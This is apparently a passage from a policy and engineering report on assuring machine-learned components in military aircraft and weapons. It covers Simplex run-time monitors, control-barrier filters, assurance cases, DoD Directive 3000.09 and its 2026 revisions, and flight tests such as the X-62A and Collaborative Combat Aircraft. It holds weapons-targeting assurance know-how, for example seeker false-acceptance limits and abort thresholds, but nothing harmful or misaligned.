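Guidance for reinforcement learning, which many learned flight controllers use, is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) included such guidance in a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

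## Run-time monitors around an unproven component

The controllers in the closed-loop competitions had fewer than about a thousand neurons, and a programme may want to fly a much larger one. The programme can still prove that the aircraft will stay within a limit such as "never descend below 150 metres" if a simpler controller takes over in time whenever the aircraft gets too close to that limit. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to a method for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

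### The Simplex arrangement

A Simplex system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state the aircraft would reach by following that command.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If so, a switch passes on the proposed command. If not, it passes on the backup's command instead.

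Suppose the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover. The monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another such state. If the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes control and keeps the aircraft within its limits. The aircraft therefore never exceeds them, however the learned controller works. The programme has to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can all be small enough for ordinary methods.

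The monitor must check more than whether the aircraft is within its limits now. In a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory and university researchers, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can save it. If φ(t, x) is the state that the backup reaches t seconds after starting from x, the permitted states are

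S = {x : φ(t, x) is within the limits for every t ≥ 0}

Engineers can calculate S in advance and store it, but this becomes impractical with many variables. If S isn't stored, the monitor simulates the backup for a fixed time during operation and checks that it ends in a state that can be held safely indefinitely, such as a level circle for an aircraft or a standstill for a car. A single simulated path leaves out gusts and sensor errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes basing the switching decision on reachability analysis, which can cover a range of paths if it runs fast enough.

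### A stopping-distance example

Take an aircraft sinking at v metres per second, with a backup that pulls up and reduces the sink rate by a metres per second every second. It loses v² ÷ (2a) metres before levelling off, so the monitor must require

height ≥ 150 + v² ÷ (2a)

At v = 60 and a = 10, this is 330 metres. But suppose the takeover takes half a second, during which the learned controller accelerates the descent at 10 metres per second squared. The aircraft then falls 31 metres and is sinking at 65 metres per second when the pull-up begins, so the monitor must act at 393 metres.

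| Sink rate | Minimum height, immediate takeover | With half-second delay | With delay and a weaker pull-up (a = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 170 m | 193 m | 200 m |
| 40 m/s | 230 m | 273 m | 298 m |
| 60 m/s | 330 m | 393 m | 445 m |
| 80 m/s | 470 m | 553 m | 643 m |

If engineers assume a = 10 but a heavily loaded aircraft achieves only 8, a takeover at 393 metres lets it sink to about 97 metres. The monitor and the switch both work, but the proof fails because one number describing the backup is wrong. Engineers can add a margin, but every extra metre is height that the learned controller can't use.

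### Control-barrier filters

A switch gives the learned controller full authority just above the threshold and none just below it. Near the threshold, control may pass back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

A control-barrier filter instead makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe. For the sinking aircraft, let m = height − 150 − v² ÷ (2a) be the remaining margin. The filter lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size:

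dm/dt ≥ −γ × m

If the command would increase the sink rate by w metres per second every second, this becomes

w ≤ a × (γ × m ÷ v − 1)

With γ = 0.5, a = 10 and v = 60, the controller may steepen the descent by up to 2.5 at a height of 480 metres. If it commands 5, the filter reduces that to 2.5. At 390 metres the filter requires the controller to ease the descent by at least 5, and at 330 metres, where the margin is zero, by the full 10. When there are several controls, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest permitted command. This can take little computation. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a related filter took about 350 microseconds per calculation on a small microcontroller and stopped a drone from crossing a barrier at 104 kilometres per hour.

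Researchers disagree about whether filters or Simplex is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters partly because they avoid chattering, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering as a drawback of filters. According to the paper, the main weakness of Simplex is that the learned controller can use only the region engineers have certified for the backup.

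A filter has now flown on a fighter. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A, with a human pilot in place of a learned controller. It avoids the optimisation by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β × h)

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how early the filter intervenes. The main backup was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g. The aircraft stayed within the height and position limits but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height floor, and lost speed rapidly in some tests.

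A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty network. But the mathematical guarantee covers only an aircraft modelled as a point mass in still air, and the speed losses show that enforcing limits on some quantities can cause problems with another that has no limit.

### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM International first published a practice for run-time assurance in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backups. The input manager checks that sensor data are valid and consistent before the other parts use them.

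The standard sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers a backup, and crossing the outer one means that the system has failed. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also calculate where the arrangement works:

coverage = (all states that some backup can handle) ∩ (all states that some monitor can handle)

If the monitor detects a dangerous descent at any speed but the pull-up works only above 100 metres per second, the system has no coverage below that speed and must not operate there. Designers should probably apply the formula to each hazard separately. Otherwise, a state could count as covered because a monitor detects an approaching geofence and a backup avoids the ground, even though no backup would turn the aircraft away from the fence in that state.

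ASTM also recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate, and warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a good controller.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has flown a Simplex system on the F-16 since 2014, with the human pilot as the unproven controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It takes over if that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so its accuracy is limited by theirs.

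In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, perhaps as of an earlier date. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber, writing for the laboratory in 2024, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

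This is good evidence that a simple backup can save aircraft in service, but calculating its failure rate would also require counts of missed collisions and false activations. The comparison with a learned controller is imperfect because pilots rarely fly at the ground by mistake, and a network trained to fly low might trigger the system on every flight.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions only third. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. Pilot trust is not a constraint when a learned controller flies the aircraft, so a programme could choose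 a more cautious margin and accept less low flying.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check height using a few reliable measurements, but no comparable measurement shows that a seeker has mistaken a bus for a tank. Perception monitors therefore usually estimate how much an image differs from the training data. The score might be the network's lack of confidence, disagreement among several networks, or the distance-based surprise measure described earlier. The system rejects the classification if the score passes a threshold.

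Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and 200 of 10,000 images on a mission are unfamiliar. It flags 160 unfamiliar images and 490 familiar ones, so three-quarters of its alarms are false, and it misses the other 40 unfamiliar images. On video at 30 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 79% of seconds if frames were independent. Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response.

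Unfamiliar images aren't necessarily the ones that a network gets wrong. The rotated-digit experiment by Cody and colleagues gives a rough measure of the mismatch, although it did not test a run-time monitor. A monitor that rejected their uncovered images, the ones with combinations missing from the training data, would have caught only about 7% of the network's errors at a rotation of 15 degrees, and about four in five of its alarms would have been for digits that the network classified correctly. At 90 degrees it would have caught about 35% of the errors. Other detectors may do much better, but testers should measure them against the network's errors as well as against unfamiliar images.

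The hypothetical seeker misses every netted vehicle at long range in fog. But if its training data included many such images, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag them.

Many of these detectors are themselves learned or depend on the network's internal outputs, so they lose the main advantage of Simplex, a monitor simple enough to verify. Retraining the network can also make the old threshold wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and favours different algorithms or sensors, because copies of one design can share its faults. A radar with simple, verified processing might confirm that an object is ahead of a vehicle, which is enough to justify braking, but it would be much harder to verify that the object is a tank.

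### Testing the monitor

The two guidebooks that the Pentagon published in 2025 both recommend run-time assurance, with different emphasis. In its February guidebook on AI-enabled systems, DoD describes a decision module that chooses between a learned model and a less capable but more dependable one. The module might check whether the system's state was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen then, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the answer. DoD wants testers to verify that:

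- the monitor can tell in real time when the learned model is dependable
- switching works promptly in both directions
- the alternative performs the mission adequately when it takes over
- the parts do not interact harmfully
- a human backup, if there is one, can respond in time despite fatigue or inattention
- the whole arrangement works within the available power and cooling

The September guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), treats run-time assurance mainly as a way to test more aggressively. A deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy can bring the vehicle to a fail-safe condition, so testers can explore risky behaviour without losing the vehicle. The guidebook acknowledges that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Both guidebooks also warn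 that run-time assurance adds complexity and needs its own verification.

A monitor, like the second lock on a fuze, can make a low failure rate easier to demonstrate, because the system fails only if both the controller and the monitor fail, so their failure rates are multiplied. But testers must measure the monitor's rate in the dangerous situations that this controller creates. A frozen height sensor could mislead the controller and also keep the monitor from detecting the danger, and the monitor would then fail much more often than in tests with a working sensor.

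Hobbs and colleagues claim that changing the main controller doesn't require repeating the safety verification. This holds if engineers have proved that the monitor and backup keep the system safe for every possible command. If they have only tested them, a retrained controller may reach situations that the tests missed. Testers should therefore record every intervention, since an increase after retraining would be an early warning. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against a monitor where a simple controller can do the whole job.

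### Geofences, time limits and targets

Some limits on a weapon, such as a geofence, suit this approach well. The radius of an aircraft's level turn is v² ÷ (g × tan of the bank angle), so an aircraft flying straight at a geofence at 200 metres per second must begin a 60-degree banked turn at least 2.4 kilometres away, plus an allowance for the time taken to roll. A monitor can check that distance if it has the aircraft's correct position. An enemy who can falsify GPS signals might let the weapon cross the fence or trigger the monitor needlessly. Run-time assurance therefore seems to be both an additional defence against attack, as the Department of Defense lists it, and something more to attack, as Hobbs and colleagues count it.

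Time limits are even simpler to check. DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, requires a system to complete an engagement in a time frame consistent with the commander's intent, obtain further orders, or terminate the engagement. A monitor can enforce the limit with a clock once someone has expressed that intent in minutes.

The choice of target is harder to monitor. A monitor can compare coordinates with an approved area or a no-strike list, but whether an attack is lawful may depend on whether a tank's crew are surrendering, who is in the building beside it, and how much the target matters to the battle. A simple sensor reading can't answer these questions, and a second network added to judge them would be another unproven component. A geofence can limit where a mistaken attack happens, and a commander can choose an area with few civilians, but the monitor would still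 allow an attack on a bus inside that area.

Simplex also depends on the backup being able to reach a state that is safe indefinitely. A drone may be able to return to its own side and circle, but a missile that aborts has to come down somewhere, perhaps with a live warhead. An interceptor seconds from an incoming missile may have no safe alternative, because aborting could mean losing the ship it is defending. Aborting a strike on a parked vehicle may only waste one missile and require a second attempt. The programme therefore has to set the abort threshold separately for each mission, and someone with authority has to decide how many missed targets are acceptable to prevent one wrongful attack.

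## Combining the evidence for an approval

When an official decides whether to field the seeker, the programme may have a coverage table, a list of failures from a scenario search, a pass in a statistical test and a few thousand robustness proofs. These results have no common unit, so the official cannot average a proof about one image with a detection rate. Neither helps the official decide whether 90% was the right requirement.

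Engineers usually combine such results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They begin with one broad claim, break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and write down what they are still assuming.

### A case for the seeker

Suppose the top claim is that, within its approved operating envelope, the seeker detects at least 90% of valid vehicles, accepts at most 1% of non-targets, and creates no other unacceptable risk. A short version of the case might look like this:

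| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The two limits suit the mission | Analysis of missions and likely targets | The share of valid targets among the objects the seeker will meet |
| 2. The tests cover the operating envelope | Combinatorial coverage of the six factors | No important factor is missing from the list |
| 3. The seeker meets both limits on average | 29 detections in a row and 299 non-targets without a false acceptance, which give 95% confidence for each limit | Trials are independent and match the operational profile |
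| 4. No approved condition is much worse than the average | Scenario search, then repeated trials of suspect conditions | The search would have found any other weak condition |
| 5. The network reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones | Paired live and rendered images | The match also holds where there are no live data |
| 6. Tiny changes to an image do not change the answer | Robustness proofs | Other images behave like the ones in the proofs |
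| 7. The missile stays within its permitted area and time | Run-time monitor | The missile's position and clock are correct |

All seven apply to one version of the network.

Evidence for one sub-claim can change the top claim. If the scenario search shows that the seeker fails on netted vehicles at long range in fog, the programme can exclude long-range shots in fog from the approved envelope. This removes 96 of the 864 combinations, including all 48 in which the seeker fails. The programme then has to discard any acceptance trials flown at long range in fog and check that the rest are still sufficient. The case also needs an eighth sub-claim, that crews can judge range and visibility before firing and will obey the restriction.

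### A framework for the Pentagon

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose this approach for DoD in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Their top claim for every system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life.

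They want one argument because separate offices now review performance, safety, cybersecurity and legality, and all of them can miss the same weakness. In their example, a security team looks for ordinary software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither tests whether a printed patch in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. For the seeker, the equivalent of the patch would be a pattern painted on a bus.

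The process has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Developers describe the system and its use, define the claims, and agree what evidence each claim needs and who will accept it.
2. **Establish.** They test, analyse the results, fix problems and check the fixes, repeating this until the reviewers accept the top claim.
3. **Maintain.** After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. Retraining counts as a modification that they must manage.

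Kapusta and colleagues expect this to speed up fielding, because programmes can reuse existing safety and security documents and avoid repeating tests. That seems plausible, but they cite no programme that has tried it, and they acknowledge that practical use needs more detail.

The framework also sets no required level of performance or risk. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Two seekers with identical evidence could therefore differ in status if one had stricter reviewers. This makes the first phase especially important, because reviewers agree on their criteria then, before they see any results.

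### The York method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is narrower and more detailed. It covers only the learned component, and it takes the safety requirements for the whole system as its starting point. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument as well as the evidence:

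| Stage | What the seeker team would do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Identify which of the missile's safety requirements depend on the network |
| Requirements | Turn "do not attack buses" into measurable limits, such as the 1%, and state the conditions in which they apply |
| Data | Show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | Justify the choice of network and training method |
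| Verification | Test the trained network on data kept from its developers |
| Deployment | Show that it still meets its requirements inside the missile, and plan for its errors |

AMLAS supplies a template for the argument at each stage, so a reviewer can see when a team has skipped a step. A completed template can still contain a weak argument. For example, the team could complete the data stage by showing that all 149 pairs of conditions appear in the images, even if every tank in them has a warm engine. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote the method mainly for supervised learning, so it suits the seeker better than a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

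### Confirmation bias and confidence

The best-known criticism of assurance cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The usual example is a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and had treated the case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

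One reply is to put the counter-arguments into the case. Engineers call them defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. For the seeker, an independent team might write:

- Every tank in the trials had a warm engine.
- The 299 non-targets came from only ten flights.
- The scenario search could have missed a small region of failures.
- An enemy may use netting unlike any in the tests.

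The programme can answer the first by flying against cold tanks and the second by counting each flight, rather than each frame, as one trial. It can answer the third, at least partly, by planting known faults and seeing how many the search finds. The programme can't resolve the fourth by testing, so the official has to accept that risk or restrict the weapon's use.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed measuring confidence by the number of defeaters a team has eliminated, which here is three out of four. The count is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't a probability. The one remaining doubt may matter more than the other three together, and a team can improve its score by listing and eliminating trivial doubts. The count also omits any doubt that nobody thought of.

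A second criticism is that reviewers can be confident in each sub-claim but much less confident in the case as a whole. Suppose they are 95% sure of each of the seven sub-claims. If their doubts are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. It could be as low as 65% if no two sub-claims can be false together, or as high as 95% if they are all false in the same circumstances. The doubts are unlikely to be independent, because a bad simulator could undermine sub-claims 2, 4 and 5 at once. And if someone splits one sub-claim into two and is 95% sure of each half, the independent figure drops to 66%, although nothing about the seeker has changed.

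The 95% figures don't all mean the same thing. The 95% from an acceptance test is not the probability that the seeker is good, and a proof has no confidence level. An expert's 95% confidence that the list of factors is complete may be little more than a feeling.

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate overall confidence, using Bayesian networks or subjective logic, which represents doubt as a separate number. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed a group of these methods in 2017. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their proponents had mostly supported them with illustrative examples rather than experiments. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby are more cautious in their "Assurance 2.0" work. They want reviewers to establish first that the assurance argument is logically sound and has no unanswered defeaters, and then to judge whether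 the remaining doubts are tolerable.

That seems the right order for a weapon. Numbers are useful for the parts of the case that rest on a sampling model, such as sub-claim 3. A single percentage for the whole case would mostly reflect the guesses put into it, so an official would learn more from the column of assumptions.

### What US approvers demand

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It doesn't require an assurance case, but it requires most of the evidence that would go into one.

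The testing duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Programmes must carry out "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Tests must show that AI is robust according to its design requirements, and that the military can quickly reprogramme it on new data. After initial operational testing, any change needs further tests to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Quick reprogramming and retesting conflict, because every retraining weakens the evidence collected on the previous version.

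Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The same seeker, with the same network and error rates, could be part of a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on how forces use it. If an operator selects a particular tank and the network only guides the missile to it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no such review. If the operator sends the missile to find any tank in an area, the weapon is autonomous, because DoD does not accept a general type of vehicle as a "specific target group".

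Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

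At the first review, reviewers check the design and the test plans. At the second, they check the test results, operators' training, protection against tampering, the legal review, and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. Several defensive uses are exempt, such as using operator-supervised weapons to intercept attacks on a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defence act includes a section on notification of these waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

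An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. DoD does not define how different a retrained network must be to need one.

The directive also doesn't set a maximum failure rate, a sample size or a confidence level. Testing must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and programmes must reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives. DoD did expect numerical limits, since it made the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

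There is a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of a general policy, because an interceptor defending a ship in open sea and a missile used against tanks near a town should not have the same limit on false acceptances. But the fuze standard shows that a military can set strict numbers for a well-defined event. A programme could set numerical limits for its own weapon before the first review, so that officials at the second can compare the results with them.

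DoD Manual 5000.101 gives operational testers more detail but again sets no pass marks. Its suggested measures of test adequacy include how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features in the test data match those in the operational environment. The test strategy must include data cards, model cards and a plan for monitoring the system in service. Testers should seek contracts that give them access to the developers' data and trained parameters. A trusted agent helps maintain the test data. Live-fire testing must include attempts to poison the data and deceive the model.

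A weapon with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning still has to meet the directive's general duties, even though the manual excludes it.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers governance, development and assurance over the whole life of an AI system, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to oversee how they apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI.

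### The changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and an annual review. No updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to what approvers demand. The memorandum also ordered standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national-security AI within 120 days, but the government may classify some of them.

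The order calls for rigorous testing and faster adoption, without specifying how the directive's testing duties should change. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions. Even a small change could matter a great deal, because the definitions determine whether the tank-hunting seeker gets a senior review.

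Congress may put the testing duties into law. On 8 June, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would make DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, even if they are not on the office's oversight list. The under secretary for research and engineering would review each weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The bill repeats much of the directive's wording, including "consistent with the potential consequences", and its testing provisions set no numerical thresholds.

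The bill's main addition is a three-year limit on each verification. A "substantially similar" variant would also count as verified. A time limit is better than an open-ended approval, but developers can retrain a network many times in three years. A retrained seeker may appear substantially similar on paper and still accept buses as targets when its predecessor rejected them. The bill separately requires testing of changes made after initial operational testing, so much would depend on how strictly DOT&E applied that requirement.

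The Senate Armed Services Committee put largely the same provisions into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give later assurance cases evidence from real use. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds when the office would be taking on the new work.

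The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June, but it had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it that month. The House was considering its own version, and on 30 June it rejected the proposed terms of debate by 224 votes to 198, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House then postponed a motion to reconsider that vote. At the start of July, the testing provisions were still a proposal.

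## What military programmes have used

A new test method usually passes through four stages: officials name it in guidance, somebody builds a usable tool, a test programme reports using it, and an official cites its results in a decision to field a weapon. Most methods for testing learned components have reached the second stage. In the public record, programmes rely mainly on live trials, with simulation beforehand and safeguards during them, though classified programmes may have gone further.

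### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-documented case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that DARPA used to test machine-learning pilots in dogfights in its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the teams tested their software in simulation, then in simulation with real hardware, and only then in flight.

The first campaign took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights, in which its own agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range and DARPA's agents fought simulated opponents in dogfights. DARPA (2023) names four developers whose agents flew. It also says using the X-62A saved a year or more by letting the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft.

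Either a safety-trip system or the pilots on board could take control from the agent. An AFRL official said the trip system let the team revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

By September 2023 the DARPA team had made 21 test flights and moved on to dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

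Kohler also reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. The safeguards made it reasonable to fly such new software, but because the software kept changing, the flights can't be counted as 21 trials of one component. Even if they could, 21 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate per flight was below about 13%, at 95% confidence.

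The public measurements are mostly about safety. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, mentions a rule that stopped a fight if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet. Officials told Defense One (2024) that there were still gaps between simulation and flight, but they withheld the win-loss record. A later project, Have Remy, tested whether a training method could prepare agents to move from simulation to real flight, and the researchers told Aerospace America that it did.

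Planning for such flights also included hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the whole system could become unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hazard analysis for a neural network that controls an aircraft flying in formation with another. The network was backed by two run-time monitors, its own and the test aircraft's safety trips, and by a safety pilot. The plan required engineers to simulate every scenario before flying it.

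In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a live T-38 jet. Until then, the X-62A's agents had not had to interpret real sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many the agent attempted. If every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, the results would support a success rate of at least 92% with 90% confidence. Treating each flight as one trial lowers the minimum success rate to 75%.

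A parallel programme tested another developer's agent and stricter safety rules meant to keep aircraft within user-set limits, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Singletary and colleagues flew a separate control-barrier filter on the X-62A, but it supervised a human pilot, so it is less direct evidence about monitoring a machine-learning agent.

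### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. "Autonomy" in this programme covers both hand-written and learned software, and the Air Force has published little about how much of each it uses.

The evidence about learned control is clearer for an earlier drone, the XQ-58A. A machine-learning agent flew it on a three-hour sortie in July 2023, and AFRL reported that the flight proved a "multi-layer safety framework".

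The U.S. Air Force owns a standard software architecture for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which lets it try different companies' autonomy software on the same aircraft. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes semi-autonomous flights with Collins software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. By 25 February 2026, the YFQ-44A had flown with two autonomy packages and begun tests with inert weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. Having two packages on one airframe would suit differential testing, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone has done this.

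Operators joined the testing early. In an April 2026 exercise, an operational unit worked with the Air Force's test wing and flew the YFQ-44A to develop tactics, which the Air Force calls "operator-driven experimentation" (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*, 2026). In September, Trevithick reported that the drones would join a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time (*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026). By October, an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, 2026).

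These milestones show that the aircraft can fly, accept commands and carry weapons. The Air Force has not published error rates or the range of conditions in which the autonomy works. It has nevertheless awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics while three other firms compete to supply the autonomy system, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. Buying the airframe first is sensible if the software is easy to replace, but it means the production decision can't have been based on acceptance tests of the final autonomy software.

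Air Force officials want 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). That schedule may add pressure.

### Maven and aided target recognition

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses neural networks to find objects such as vehicles in drone video and other imagery. After the first deployment late that year, engineers had to retrain the detectors within days because the scenery differed from the training video. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said there was more scrub and there were fewer buildings, for example.

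Bloomberg published the most useful public measurements in February 2024. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. The comparison with people and the breakdown by weather make these figures more informative than an overall average, but they omit false alarms and the number of images. Maven was already in use at the time. The Army could accept a weak detector because analysts checked its output, but that arrangement would not suit a missile seeker.

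Aided target recognition puts similar detectors in armoured vehicles. They mark possible targets on a display, and the crew decides whether to fire. In 2019 the Army said publicly that it wanted one such project, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, to engage targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. That goal applies to the crew and the machine together. A detector could help meet it and still mark too many buses as targets, if crews under pressure accept its suggestions without checking.

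The Army's night-vision laboratory has released a collection of infrared and visible-light video that many researchers use to train and test vehicle detectors. In the video, military and civilian vehicles drive in circles at distances of up to five kilometres, by day and by night. This is close to a factorial design, since each vehicle appears from every side at each distance. But all the vehicles are moving with their engines running, so the collection can't be used to test whether a detector would miss a parked tank with a cold engine.

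### Navy vehicles and scenario search

The clearest public case of scenario search in a military test is the Navy's 2017 Keyport trial, described earlier, which compared an underwater vehicle's decisions at sea with the simulator's predictions. The vehicle's software was hand-written, and there is no public record of a naval test that used scenario search on a learned component.

### Wartime use and other countries

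CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) mentions reports that basic autonomy has guided drones in Ukraine and that Israel has used AI for targeting in Gaza. In both wars, forces had strong reasons to field systems before completing peacetime tests.

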